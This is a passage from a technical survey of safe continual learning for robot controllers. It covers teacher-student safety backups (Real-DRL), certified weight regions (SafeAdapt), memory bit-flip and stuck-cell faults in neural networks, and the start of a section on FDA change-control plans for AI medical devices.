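The next test used a simulated Go2, the four-legged robot from the adaptation experiments, on rough ground with unexpected patches of ice. The robot had to pass four waypoints without falling or hitting anything. The table shows how each controller did after 4,500 training episodes.

| Controller | Outcome | Waypoints | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
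| CLF-DRL | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | Hit an obstacle | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Hit an obstacle | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

CLF-DRL and Phy-DRL both reward the student for moving towards safer states, and Phy-DRL also adds the fixed model-based command, but neither has a backup. Neural Simplex and runtime assurance have backups that rely on a fixed model, whereas Real-DRL's teacher recalculates its model at each takeover. The teacher finished the course by itself, so learning mainly made the robot faster and more efficient. The table gives one outcome per controller, which is too few to estimate how often each would fail.

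An earlier version of the experiment shows that the robot's safety depends on which limits are chosen. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) limited the robot's forward speed to within 0.4 metres per second of its target and its body height to within 15 centimetres. The backup's safety proof covered speed and height, while a separate navigation program handled obstacles. After 1,500 episodes, the robot using their system hit an obstacle. It finished the course when tested after 3,000 and 4,500 episodes.

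Real-DRL's version of the height limit let the robot be up to 60 centimetres above or below its target height. Cai and colleagues had set the target at 30 centimetres for the same robot. With a similar target, a robot lying flat on the ground would still be within Real-DRL's limit. Real-DRL also limited the robot's tilt, which can detect a robot that tips over but not one whose legs fold evenly beneath it.

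### Tests on a real robot

Both groups of researchers also used a real Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot. They trained the student in simulation at 0.6 metres per second and then commanded the real robot to walk at 0.35. Each episode lasted 15 seconds.

Cao and colleagues report that the original policy did not keep the robot safe, and neither did 20 episodes of learning without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed within its limits from the first episode. This is mainly evidence about the teacher, because the student had hardly begun to learn. The better evidence about the student comes from episode 20, after 300 seconds of practice, when the researchers switched the teacher off and the robot still walked safely.

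Mao and colleagues repeated this test with Real-DRL, also with 300 seconds of practice. They then added random disturbances to the student's commands while people dropped loads of about 1.8 kilograms on the robot's back, pushed it from the side, or kicked it during a fault that interrupted its computing or communications. The robot stayed safe in the demonstrations, meaning that its speed stayed between −0.25 and 0.95 metres per second and its body height between 12 and 36 centimetres. The researchers do not report how many times they tried each combination.

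The A1 learned in five minutes, far less than the 14 hours SAC would have needed for a million steps on the damaged walker. The tasks were very different, though, because the A1 had all its legs and started with a gait that nearly worked. Nobody tested whether it could still walk at 0.6 metres per second afterwards, so the experiments do not show whether it kept its old skill.

### What the theorem guarantees

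Real-DRL's safety theorem concerns the teacher and makes no assumption about how well the student has learned. It applies when the robot is at the edge of the reduced limits, the solver finds a suitable F, and the model error h stays below a known bound near the teacher's target. Under these conditions, while the teacher is in control, the robot stays inside the safety set, the commands stay within their permitted range, and the robot eventually returns to the region where the student may act.

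The main step in the proof tracks D, the squared distance from the teacher's target, weighted by a matrix that the solver provides:

D(next) < α·D + κ·(1 + φ)/φ.

Here α is the share of D that may remain after one step, κ is the bound on the squared model error, weighted in the same way, and φ is a tuning constant. With the cart-pole's settings (α = 0.9, κ = 0.0008, φ = 0.01), each step keeps at most 90% of D and adds at most 0.081. D therefore settles below 0.81, which satisfies the theorem's condition that this figure be less than 0.96. If the largest possible model error were more than about 9% greater, the figure would exceed 0.96 and the guarantee would no longer apply.

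The older proof for the SeC-Learning Machine assumes that the model error h shrinks to zero when the robot reaches the teacher's target. A dragging leg that always pulls to one side would violate this assumption. Real-DRL's theorem is less strict and allows a steady error if it is small enough.

The published settings for the four-legged robots do not satisfy Real-DRL's theorem. It considers a region, called a patch, in which every quantity lies within θ times its limit of the teacher's target. The robot must start inside this patch, which requires

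(1 − χ)·η < θ.

For the simulated Go2, χ is 0.15, η is 0.6 and θ is 0.3, so the left side is 0.51 and the robot starts outside the patch. The paper gives two values of η for the real A1. With 0.6, the robot also starts outside. With 0.3, it starts inside, but D could settle as high as 0.77, and the theorem requires it to be below 0.49. These values may be misprints, but as published, the proof does not cover either robot, and the evidence for their safety comes from the experiments.

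### When a fault changes the model

The teacher's plan depends on A and B, and a hardware fault can change both. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha had already pointed out in *RSimplex* (2018) that a physical failure may invalidate a Simplex system's safety envelope, because engineers calculate the envelope for the undamaged machine.

For example, suppose the cart from the first section must stay within 1 metre of its target, and a teacher takes over at 0.6 metres with the command u = −0.8x. With a healthy motor, the cart moves to 0.12 metres in one step. At half strength, it moves more slowly but stays safe, reaching 0.36 metres. With crossed wires, the teacher's first command moves it to 1.08 metres, past the limit. The model error is 0.24 metres at half strength and 0.96 metres with crossed wires.

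To handle changing conditions, Mao and colleagues recalculate A, B and the patch from the robot's measured state whenever the teacher takes over. On a simulated surface covered with random stones, a teacher with a recalculated model kept the robot safe, while one with a fixed model failed.

The teacher recalculates its model by putting the latest measurements into equations for a working robot, but it doesn't learn a new model. For the four-legged robots, the only part of A that changes is a rotation matrix based on the body's roll, pitch and yaw. B stays constant because it only converts the body's commanded accelerations into changes in velocity. A motor at half strength therefore doesn't change B, and the whole effect of the fault goes into h. Another program has to turn the accelerations into motor torques, and a broken leg could make its calculations wrong too.

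Real-DRL has a second defence for large model errors. At each step, it compares the measured state with the model's prediction. If the difference exceeds the bound, the teacher adds a command meant to cancel it. For the half-strength cart, the predicted position is 0.12 metres and the measured one is 0.36, so the extra command should be −0.24. The cart then ends the next step at about 0.10 metres, compared with 0.22 without the correction. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, probably because of a misprint, and would push the cart the wrong way, leaving it at about 0.34 metres.

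Compensation can reduce the effect of a weak motor, but even with the sign corrected, it makes a reversed motor more dangerous because the calculation divides the error by the healthy machine's B. With crossed wires, the cart is at 1.08 metres instead of 0.12, and the correction of −0.96 pushes it further out. After the second step it is at 2.90 metres, compared with 1.94 without the correction.

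RSimplex checks for model errors more directly. A separate monitor estimates how much the machine's behaviour differs from the model, and the backup takes over when the estimate passes a threshold, even if the machine is still well inside its envelope. The backup itself can be an L1 adaptive controller, like those used in later aircraft research. Wang and colleagues give the example of a cart with damaged wheels and more friction. Their proof assumes known bounds on the effect of each failure, a minimum time between failures, and no sensor or actuator failures.

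Sensor faults can keep the trigger from working. If a frozen sensor reports a safe body height while the robot sinks, the teacher may never take over. Researchers are extending Simplex to the software that interprets sensor data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), one example of this work, notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to design faults they share.

### When the remaining hardware is too weak

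An accurate model does not help if the damaged machine is too weak to recover. Suppose the cart stands on a slope that moves it outward by 0.1 metres per step, and its motor can pull it back by at most 0.15. At half strength the motor can pull it back by only 0.075, so even at maximum pull the cart slides outward by 0.025 metres per step. From the takeover point at 0.6 metres, it reaches the 1-metre limit in 16 steps.

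The teacher's solver accounts for command limits, but engineers set these limits for working motors. If the system does not detect a fault, the solver may return a command that the motors cannot carry out. If it detects the fault and enters the lower limits, the solver may find no solution, which leaves the teacher without a proved command.

Cai and colleagues describe two ways for a teacher to fail. The robot may leave the safety set, or it may stay inside without ever returning to the student's region. In the second case, the teacher keeps control, and the student cannot practise the skills it needs for the damaged body. In either case, the machine needs another goal. A walking robot might lie down, for example, but only if someone has designed that manoeuvre and proved that the damaged robot can perform it.

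None of the tests of the SeC-Learning Machine or Real-DRL disabled an actuator, falsified a sensor or damaged a leg. The extra friction, ice, payloads and kicks were shifts or disturbances. The interruption in computing or communications came closest to a hardware fault, but the researchers did not identify its cause, and the motors and sensors still worked. Researchers could easily imitate a weak motor by scaling down its commands in software, as the FLAIR team did with its robot's tracks.

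## Updates confined to a region where old behaviour stays safe

A backup controller catches dangerous actions as they happen, but it does not stop the learned policy from becoming dangerous. Frequent interventions can then hide that the policy has forgotten how to behave safely. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts the network's weights instead. Before any new training starts, it calculates a region around the weights of a safe policy within which every policy stays safe on the original task. Training may change the weights only within this region. EWC also holds weights near their old values, but only with a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

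### Defining safe behaviour

An engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a forbidden state in the next step. In Frozen Lake, a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, moving into a hole is unsafe. SafeAdapt lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with its safe actions. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action in every listed state is safe.

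The most probable action can change abruptly when a weight moves slightly, which makes this definition hard to optimise. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability of the safe actions. In a state with M safe actions, it requires

total probability of safe actions > M/(M + 1).

If there are two safe actions, their total probability must exceed 2/3 to guarantee that the most probable action is safe. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions share less than 1/3. With a lower total, an unsafe action can still be the most probable, for example when the safe actions have probabilities of 38% and 23% (61% in total) and an unsafe action has 39%.

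### Certifying a box of weights

SafeAdapt gives each weight θ its own permitted range, from θ − α to θ + α. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension per weight. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) provides the procedure for choosing the widths. An optimiser makes the box as large as it can while a verifier checks that every policy inside still meets the requirement.

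The verifier cannot test these policies one by one, so it runs the network's calculations on ranges of values. If an input is 2 and its weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the product lies between 1.0 and 1.4. Each layer combines the ranges from the layer before, until the verifier has upper and lower limits on the score of every action. For each state, this takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

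The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones. If two later units use the same product, the calculation may assign it a value of 1.0 for one unit and 1.4 for the other, although the product has only one value at a time. These errors grow with the depth and width of the network, and the box has to shrink to compensate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers may end up with almost no room to change.

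The largest box is not always the most useful. In one example, the optimiser kept enlarging the box along weights that hardly affected the output, and the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task appeared early. SafeAdapt keeps the last saved box that passes the safety check, so it may give up some ability to learn.

### Taking a step and projecting it back

Suppose a robot next to a hole can back away, with a score of w₁, or move forward, with a score of w₂, and it takes the action with the higher score. The original safe policy has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. Setting α to 0.7 for both weights gives the box

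1.3 ≤ w₁ ≤ 2.7 and −0.2 ≤ w₂ ≤ 1.2.

The most dangerous corner of the box is w₁ = 1.3 and w₂ = 1.2. The robot still backs away there, so the whole box is safe. If α were above 0.75, that corner would fail.

Training on a new task now gives w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 1.6, which would send the robot into the hole. SafeAdapt projects these weights back into the box by moving each to the nearest value in its range, which gives w₁ = 1.3 and w₂ = 1.2, and training continues from there. Weights of w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 0.4 would have been safe, but SafeAdapt would still raise w₁ to 1.3. The box excludes many safe policies because SafeAdapt checks only whether each weight is within its range.

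The projection works with any learning algorithm that changes the weights step by step. Anisimov and colleagues used PPO.

### Results in two small worlds

In Frozen Lake, the agent learned a safe policy on one layout, then continued training after the holes were moved. In Poisoned Apple, the agent gains a point for each safe apple it collects and loses one for each poisoned apple, and the apples' positions change between tasks. The table gives averages over ten runs after training on the new layout.

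| World and method | Old layout: critical states with a safe choice | Old layout: safe runs | Old layout: reward | New layout: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, PPO with EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
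| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

After unrestricted training in Frozen Lake, the agent chose safely in 88% of critical states but still fell in nine runs out of ten, because a single wrong choice on its usual route is enough to cause a fall. In Poisoned Apple, the wrong choices were in states the agent did not visit, so every method produced safe runs. The certificate also covers those states, which matters if a disturbance pushes the agent off its usual path.

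SafeAdapt does not preserve skill the way it preserves safety, because an agent in Poisoned Apple can forget where the good apples are while still avoiding every poisoned one. In the old layout, the policy earned 1.96 before the change and 0.91 afterwards, the same as with unrestricted training.

The researchers also tried larger versions of Frozen Lake with the same network.

| Grid | Safe runs on old layout: PPO | Safe runs on old layout: EWC | Safe runs on old layout: SafeAdapt | Success on new layout: PPO and EWC | Success on new layout: SafeAdapt |
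|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6×6 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8 | 0% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On the largest grid, SafeAdapt sometimes failed to learn the new layout. Anisimov and colleagues suggest that larger grids may need a larger network, but the other two methods learned the layout with the same network, so the box that confines SafeAdapt's updates is a more likely cause. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper reports ten runs, and ten runs that each succeed or fail cannot average 88%. Seven successes out of eight would round to that figure.

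### What the proof guarantees

For any weights in the box, and in every safety-critical state of the original task, the policy's most probable action is one that the engineer's rule marks as safe. This holds after every training step, whatever the new task is and whatever data it produces. The proof needs four conditions:

- The task has a finite number of states and actions, so that the method can check every critical state.
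- Every critical state has at least one safe action.
- The original policy meets the probability requirement.
- The agent always takes its most probable action.

PPO breaks the last condition during learning because it explores by sampling actions at random. At the dangerous corner of the two-weight box, the scores of 1.3 and 1.2 correspond to probabilities of about 52% and 48%, so a robot that samples its actions would step into the hole almost half the time. The certificate therefore applies to the policy as deployed, not to exploration.

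The first two conditions are also harder to meet for robots. Dividing ten sensor readings into 20 intervals each gives about 10 trillion states, compared with 64 positions on the largest grid. Momentum is also a problem because a fast robot may be two steps from a wall and already unable to stop. The rule would have to forbid the earlier action that led there, but it checks only one step ahead. Anisimov and colleagues suggest extending it with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions and can account for later steps.

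The proof does not guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task. If there are several old tasks to protect, the weights must stay where all their boxes overlap, and each further task can only shrink that space. Anisimov and colleagues tested a single change of task, so they do not show how much room would remain after many changes.

### Why a hardware fault needs a separate argument

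The engineer's rule describes what actions do on the original system. If a fault swaps left and right in Frozen Lake, an agent with a hole to its right still chooses left, as the certificate guarantees, and falls in. The certificate remains correct because it covers only the agent's choice of action on the original task.

The box can even exclude policies that would keep the agent safe. The agent would now survive by choosing "right", but the old rule marks that action as unsafe, so no policy in the box prefers it in that state. The test worlds avoid this conflict because the network's input distinguishes the layouts. The input includes the task's identity in Frozen Lake and shows which apples are poisoned in Poisoned Apple. But a robot with crossed wires may get the same readings as a healthy one until it moves. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend checking old safety labels against the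 system's current dynamics and sensors.

Sensor faults can make a policy unsafe even if its weights never change, so keeping the weights inside a box does not prevent this. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested fixed policies over 10,000 runs per condition. One policy for a simulated robot failed in 2.9% of runs under normal conditions and in 68% with 10% noise in its readings and actions. Those failures include unfinished tasks, so the rates do not measure safety alone. They measured safety separately for a simulated car, whose policy exceeded its safety budget in 3.7% of runs under normal conditions and in 20% with noise in the sensor readings alone.

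Establishing safety on the damaged system requires learning what its actions now do. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns from experience how likely each action is to lead to each state, then recalculates which actions to block. In its tests, the first recalculation came after 1,000 episodes and changed the set of blocked actions more than any later one. Until then, the system relied on its initial assumptions, and the most optimistic version treated almost every action as safe. A damaged machine may not survive 1,000 episodes if those assumptions are wrong.

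### When the old guarantee still matters

The certificate matters again when the original conditions return. Suppose the cart's target is just in front of a wall, so any overshoot is unsafe. With a healthy motor, the cart never overshoots if its gain is at most 1. If the motor falls to half strength, a gain of 1.6 would restore the cart's original speed, but a box chosen to keep the healthy cart safe limits the gain to 1. At that gain, the weakened cart's error takes seven steps to fall below 1% of its starting size, compared with ten steps at the old gain of 0.8 and three at 1.6.

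Suppose a technician then repairs the motor. A cart that starts 10 metres away with a gain of 1.6 would head for a point 6 metres past its target and hit the wall. With a gain of 1, it stops at the target. The restriction makes the damaged cart slower, but the repaired cart is safe from its first step.

If the system knows about the repair, it can load a saved copy of the original policy. The box is more useful when the system might not notice the change, for example when a loose contact comes and goes. It also protects a healthy machine that starts adapting after a false alarm. It cannot help the cart with crossed wires, because no single gain suits both the healthy and the damaged cart.

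### A robot arm moved from simulation to reality

SafeAdapt has a proof but no hardware tests. Safe continual domain adaptation, from Josifovski and colleagues, has no proof, but it is the method the KUKA arm used to learn to reach four targets. It combines a limit on average cost with EWC.

The researchers first trained the arm in simulations that varied joint stiffness and damping widely and added 20% noise to its observations. They measured how much each weight mattered in simulation, then used EWC on the real arm to preserve this general policy. The method does not confine the weights to a certified region.

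To control risk, training adjusts each update according to the recent average cost. In simulation, the limit was 0.12, with a margin of 0.03 on either side. Above 0.15, training only reduces cost, and below 0.09 it only increases reward. In between, training does both, and if the two goals conflict, it removes the part of each goal's update that works against the other goal.

Suppose the update that increases reward changes two weights by (1, 0), and the update that reduces cost changes them by (−0.6, 0.8). Removing from each update the part that opposes the other gives (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). A small step along their average, (0.32, 0.64), improves both reward and cost.

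On the real arm, the researchers cut the cost limit to a tenth to discourage risky exploration. They capped joint speed at 20 degrees per second and ended a run if a joint reached a preset angle. The arm practised each of the four targets for 100 runs of up to 10 seconds, at most 67 minutes in total, and ended up almost equally good at each.

This is evidence that a real robot can adapt without losing its general skill, but the change was from a simulator to an arm with no failed joints. A seized joint could lie well outside the simulated conditions. The cost limit is also only a soft constraint.

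After a fault, the method has one advantage over SafeAdapt, whose rule stays fixed. EWC restricts only the policy, so the network that estimates future cost keeps learning from the real arm and can learn that a movement has become dangerous. But it learns this from runs in which a joint reaches its limit, so the arm depends on the speed cap and the automatic stop to keep those first mistakes harmless.

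## Learning on a computer whose memory is faulty

SafeAdapt's certificate protects a policy only if the computer stores the weights correctly. Each weight is a pattern of bits, and a memory fault can change it without any training. For example, a high-energy particle can flip a bit. This fault is transient because the memory cell still works, and the error disappears when the computer next writes to it. A permanently faulty cell is stuck at one value whatever the computer writes. Training can therefore overwrite a flipped bit but has to work around a stuck one.

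### What one wrong bit does

Many networks store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit, s, gives the sign, eight give the exponent E, and 23 give the fraction f:

value = (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 127).

For 0.5, s and f are 0 and E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping one bit has the following effects.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
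| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In floating-point formats, the highest exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit therefore makes almost any weight enormous. If weights are stored as 8-bit integers, a flip can change a weight by at most about half the integer range. Ma and Bloom (2026) note in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that this often removes most of the risk of catastrophic errors. Integer weights are less suited to learning, however, because many training updates are smaller than one step on an 8-bit scale.

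### RobustNCL: checking weights as they leave memory

*RobustNCL* (Putra, Zhou and Shafique, October 2026) examined how bit flips affect spiking networks that learn continually. The units of a spiking network send each other brief pulses instead of continuous values. Each unit adds up the weighted pulses it receives and sends its own pulse when the total passes a threshold, so inactive parts of the network use little energy.

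The networks learned to classify images in five or ten successive tasks and were always given each image's task. One version used a separate subnetwork for each task, while the other used one network for all tasks and replayed 2,000 stored examples. The researchers simulated a 2-gigabit memory chip and flipped random bits in it after the initial training and after each later task.

When a bit flip makes a weight extremely large, the input through that weight outweighs all the others to its unit. Bit flips also hit the untrained weights set aside for later tasks. A flip there can leave a subnetwork with a bad starting value before training begins, which can make it hard to train.

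RobustNCL records the smallest, largest and most common weight in each layer, or in each subnetwork's part of it. Whenever the computer reads a weight from memory, the program replaces it if it lies outside the recorded range. Depending on the version, the replacement is zero, the nearest limit or the most common value. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8. If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the nearest-limit version reads it as 0.8. The check misses a flip that turns 0.5 into −0.5, because −0.5 is within the range. Radiation-hardened memory holds the replacement values, and the program updates them after each task.

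The table shows average accuracy over five tasks with two image classes each, where guessing scores 50%. The protected networks used the nearest limit.

| Share of bits flipped | Subnetworks, unprotected | Subnetworks, protected | Replay, unprotected | Replay, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | not tested | not tested | 50% | 86% |

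At a rate of 10⁻⁷, about 215 of the chip's 2.1 billion bits flip. In a network with 10 million weights, this rate would flip the highest exponent bit of one weight on average. The protected networks kept their accuracy, so the errors that stayed within the range did little harm at these rates.

It is unclear why replay tolerated much higher error rates than subnetworks, since both used the same architecture and number format. On one set of clothing images, the unprotected replay network scored 87% at an error rate of 10⁻⁵ but 94% at five times that rate. Which bits flip probably matters as much as how many. The paper gives no error bars.

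RobustNCL increased processing time by up to 2.3%, memory use by less than 1% and energy use by an average of 6.35%. However, the tests simulated flips only between training phases. If a flip during training enlarged a weight before the program recorded the new range, the range could include the corrupted value and the check would accept it. The tests also used only images, so they do not show how a robot would move with the repaired weights.

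### Faults during training and during use

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) injected faults while a controller was learning. The controller learned to cross a grid without entering trap squares, and stored its estimates of future reward in either a table or a neural network. When they flipped bits in episode 900, both versions returned to a success rate above 95% with more training, but the table needed about twice as many episodes as the network.

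A trained program that no longer learns cannot recover this way. A bit flip that corrupted only one reading had a negligible effect, since later moves could make up for one bad decision. If the flip stayed in memory, it affected the whole run and did much more harm.

The effect of a permanent fault also depended on whether the bit was stuck at 0 or 1. Training tolerated up to 0.7% of bits stuck at 0 but failed noticeably with 0.2% stuck at 1. The network's weights contained about seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits, so a bit stuck at 0 usually had the correct value. A simulated drone that retrained the last two layers of its network online flew a much shorter distance before colliding when 0.1% of bits were stuck at 1.

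Wan and colleagues tried a different remedy for each stage. During training, the program explored more whenever its total reward fell by more than 25% within 50 episodes. With this change, almost all bit flips before episode 800 were harmless. But a broken motor could cause the same fall in reward, so the rule cannot be used to distinguish a memory fault from other damage.

During use, a range check with a 10% margin skipped calculations that involved abnormal values. It doubled the success rate on the grid, increased the drone's flight distance by 39%, and added less than 3% to the running time. RobustNCL's main addition is updating the ranges as the model learns.

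### How learning spreads an error

In a model that is not being trained, restoring a flipped bit repairs the damage completely. This may not work once the model has trained with the error. Suppose an input is multiplied by two weights, A and B, both equal to 0.5, so an input of 1 correctly gives 0.25. Flipping B's lowest exponent bit changes B to 1 and doubles the output to 0.5.

Further training adjusts both weights, because the output error does not show which one is wrong. With small steps, A settles at about 0.275 and B at about 0.909, which gives 0.25 again. But any older skill that also uses A now gets a signal that is 45% too weak. B has to be restored before the next update, because setting it back to 0.5 after this training would give an output of 0.14 instead of 0.25.

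Recent evidence that such errors last comes from training language models. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted calculations during training but left the stored weights alone, so any lasting damage had to come through the updates. Some errors caused a large jump in the training loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly the model relates one word to another, barely changed the loss at first but did the most damage by the end. Monitoring only the loss could miss them. The proposed protection repeats the query and key calculations and monitors the rest with less computation, adding 1.65% to 6.76% to running time.

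The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a real training run in which one machine silently produced wrong arithmetic and gradients reached a size of about a million. Error-correcting memory does not cover such faults, because they arise in the arithmetic circuits. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that repeating the latest training step can limit the damage if a monitor catches the harmful update immediately.

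If a memory fault corrupts the weights and nobody notices in time, the system may save them in its next checkpoint. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would not catch this because it only shows whether the file has changed since it was saved. *Orion* (2026) describes a similar failure caused by a software bug, in which saved weights loaded without an error but contained garbage. The developers added a check for infinite and undefined values, but it would still accept a weight of −0.5 that should be 0.5. A stronger test is to run each new checkpoint on recorded situations with known good responses before it replaces an old one. The system should also keep several older checkpoints, since the damage may not become apparent until later.

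Methods that reduce forgetting store extra data, which also needs protection from memory faults. EWC stores old weights, and a bit flip in one of them would make later training pull a healthy weight towards the wrong value. A corrupted record in a replay buffer can introduce an error into training every time it is sampled. SafeAdapt has some built-in protection because its projection returns a weight with a large error to its permitted range after each training step, but this works only if the stored ranges are intact.

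### Retraining around stuck cells

When a fault is permanent, a self-test first locates the faulty parts. The training program then holds each affected weight at its stuck value, or sets it to zero, and trains the other weights. Suppose a unit adds two nearly identical inputs with weights of 0.3 and 0.5. If the second weight sticks at 0, training can raise the first to 0.8 and restore the sum. This works only because the inputs are nearly identical.

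Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, studied faults in a chip's arithmetic units. Accuracy dropped significantly when only 0.006% of these units were faulty, but removing the affected weights and retraining kept the chip usable with up to 50% faulty. Retraining took less than 12 minutes per chip. Hanif and Shafique (2023) point out in *Reduce* that each chip needs its own retraining because the pattern of faults can differ from chip to chip.

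The faulty chip may also be unsuitable for training. In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024) simulated a stuck bit on another computer because the fault would have corrupted the gradients. For one small image classifier, a single stuck bit reduced accuracy from 63.9% to about 57%, and retraining raised it to about 63%. To retrain this way, a remote robot would need a second, healthy processor or a link to one.

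Newer results concern memristors, devices that store a weight as an electrical conductance and multiply inputs by it. Khan and Sabuj (2026), in *State-Dependent Memristor Dynamics for Device-Informed Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks*, simulated a spiking network that read handwritten digits with 95% accuracy without faults. With 30% of the cells in its first layer stuck at their lowest value, it scored 86% if the faults were present during training and 35% if they appeared afterwards. With 10% stuck at their highest value, it scored 90% if the faults were present during training and about 10%, no better than guessing, if they appeared afterwards.

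Those networks trained with their faults from the start, whereas a machine in service has to repair a network it has already trained. Khan, Han and Sengupta (2026) simulated that case in *STAR* and found that ordinary retraining often failed. Their method records the average activity of the healthy network's units for each image class. After the fault, it retrains the network to reproduce both this activity and the correct answers. This doesn't require identifying which memory cells are stuck.

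| Network and task | Cells stuck | Healthy accuracy | Ordinary retraining | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, digits | 50% | 98% | 68% | 94% |
| Convolutional, 10 image classes | 9% | 87% | 33% | 76% |
| Convolutional, 10 image classes | 12% | 87% | 13% | 73% |
| Convolutional, 100 image classes | 12% | 66% | 8% | 52% |

STAR needs labelled examples for this retraining. It also assumes that the network's old activity is still the right target. That is reasonable if only the memory has failed, but a robot that has also lost a leg needs different activity.

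Continual learning can even help cause permanent faults, because resistive memory, which includes many memristors, wears out with repeated writing. In *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) left the resistive cells unchanged and trained a small correction in ordinary memory, updating only 2.34% of the parameters. They tested this correction, which is similar to the corrective layers on the walking robots, on gradual drift but not on stuck cells.

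Storing spare copies of a network's layers avoids retraining. In *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance*, Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues (2024) tested this on a physical chip with 20,000 memristors, using a small network that had learned two tasks with EWC. They wrote each layer to the chip several times, ignored rows with stuck devices and averaged the others. Accuracy rose from 61% to 72%, within 1% of the software version. The network had learned both tasks before they wrote it to the chip, so the test does not cover learning on faulty hardware.

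### Choosing protection

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One wrong bit in a block of data | Larger clusters, arithmetic errors, bad updates | Extra memory and checking circuits |
| Range check | Extreme weights | Sign flips and other errors within the range | A few per cent more time and energy |
| Protected copy | Damage since the last good save | Errors already in the copy | Extra memory, loss of later learning |
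| Retraining | Lasting damage from stuck cells | New flips | Time, energy, data and wear |

The usual error-correcting code corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two, so it helps less when one particle flips several neighbouring bits. Ma and Bloom simulated this, with about a third of strikes flipping more than one bit. They compared the code with their own method, which estimates damaged weights from the intact ones, by measuring how long a network could run before it had to reload a clean copy. When prediction error was allowed to rise by 5%, the code and their method extended that time 1.62-fold and 2.04-fold respectively. When it was allowed to rise by 50%, the gains were 1.07-fold and 1.96-fold. Their method works only if training has arranged the weights in a particular pattern, which any later learning would have to preserve.

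Stuck cells also weaken error correction. A cell stuck at the wrong value uses up the one correction available for its block, so the error-correcting code can detect the next flip in that block but not repair it.

Reloading a clean copy suits a fixed model better than a continual learner, which loses everything it has learned since the copy was made. Frequent saving reduces that loss but leaves less time to notice a corrupted update before it is saved. For a learning controller, error-correcting memory and a range check have low enough overhead to run all the time, and each catches some errors the other misses. Retraining makes sense only after a test has shown that the fault is permanent. If the arithmetic circuits are faulty, the system should first move the training to a processor that works.

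## Getting an updated model approved: medical devices and aircraft

Developers can test a learning controller's new checkpoint before it replaces the old one, but in a medical device or an aircraft, a regulator also has to accept the change. Regulators have traditionally approved a finished design and reviewed significant changes before they reached users. That process can work for a model that its manufacturer retrains once a year, but not for one that changes its own weights every few minutes. US medical device rules now let a manufacturer get some changes approved before making them. Aviation regulators are still working out how to approve networks with fixed weights.

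### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its application for an AI-enabled device. The FDA reviews the plan and the device together, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Any other significant change still needs its own review.

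The plan has three parts, which FDA calls the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, which preceded the guidance, illustrates them with a hypothetical program for intensive care. The program reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects signs of instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

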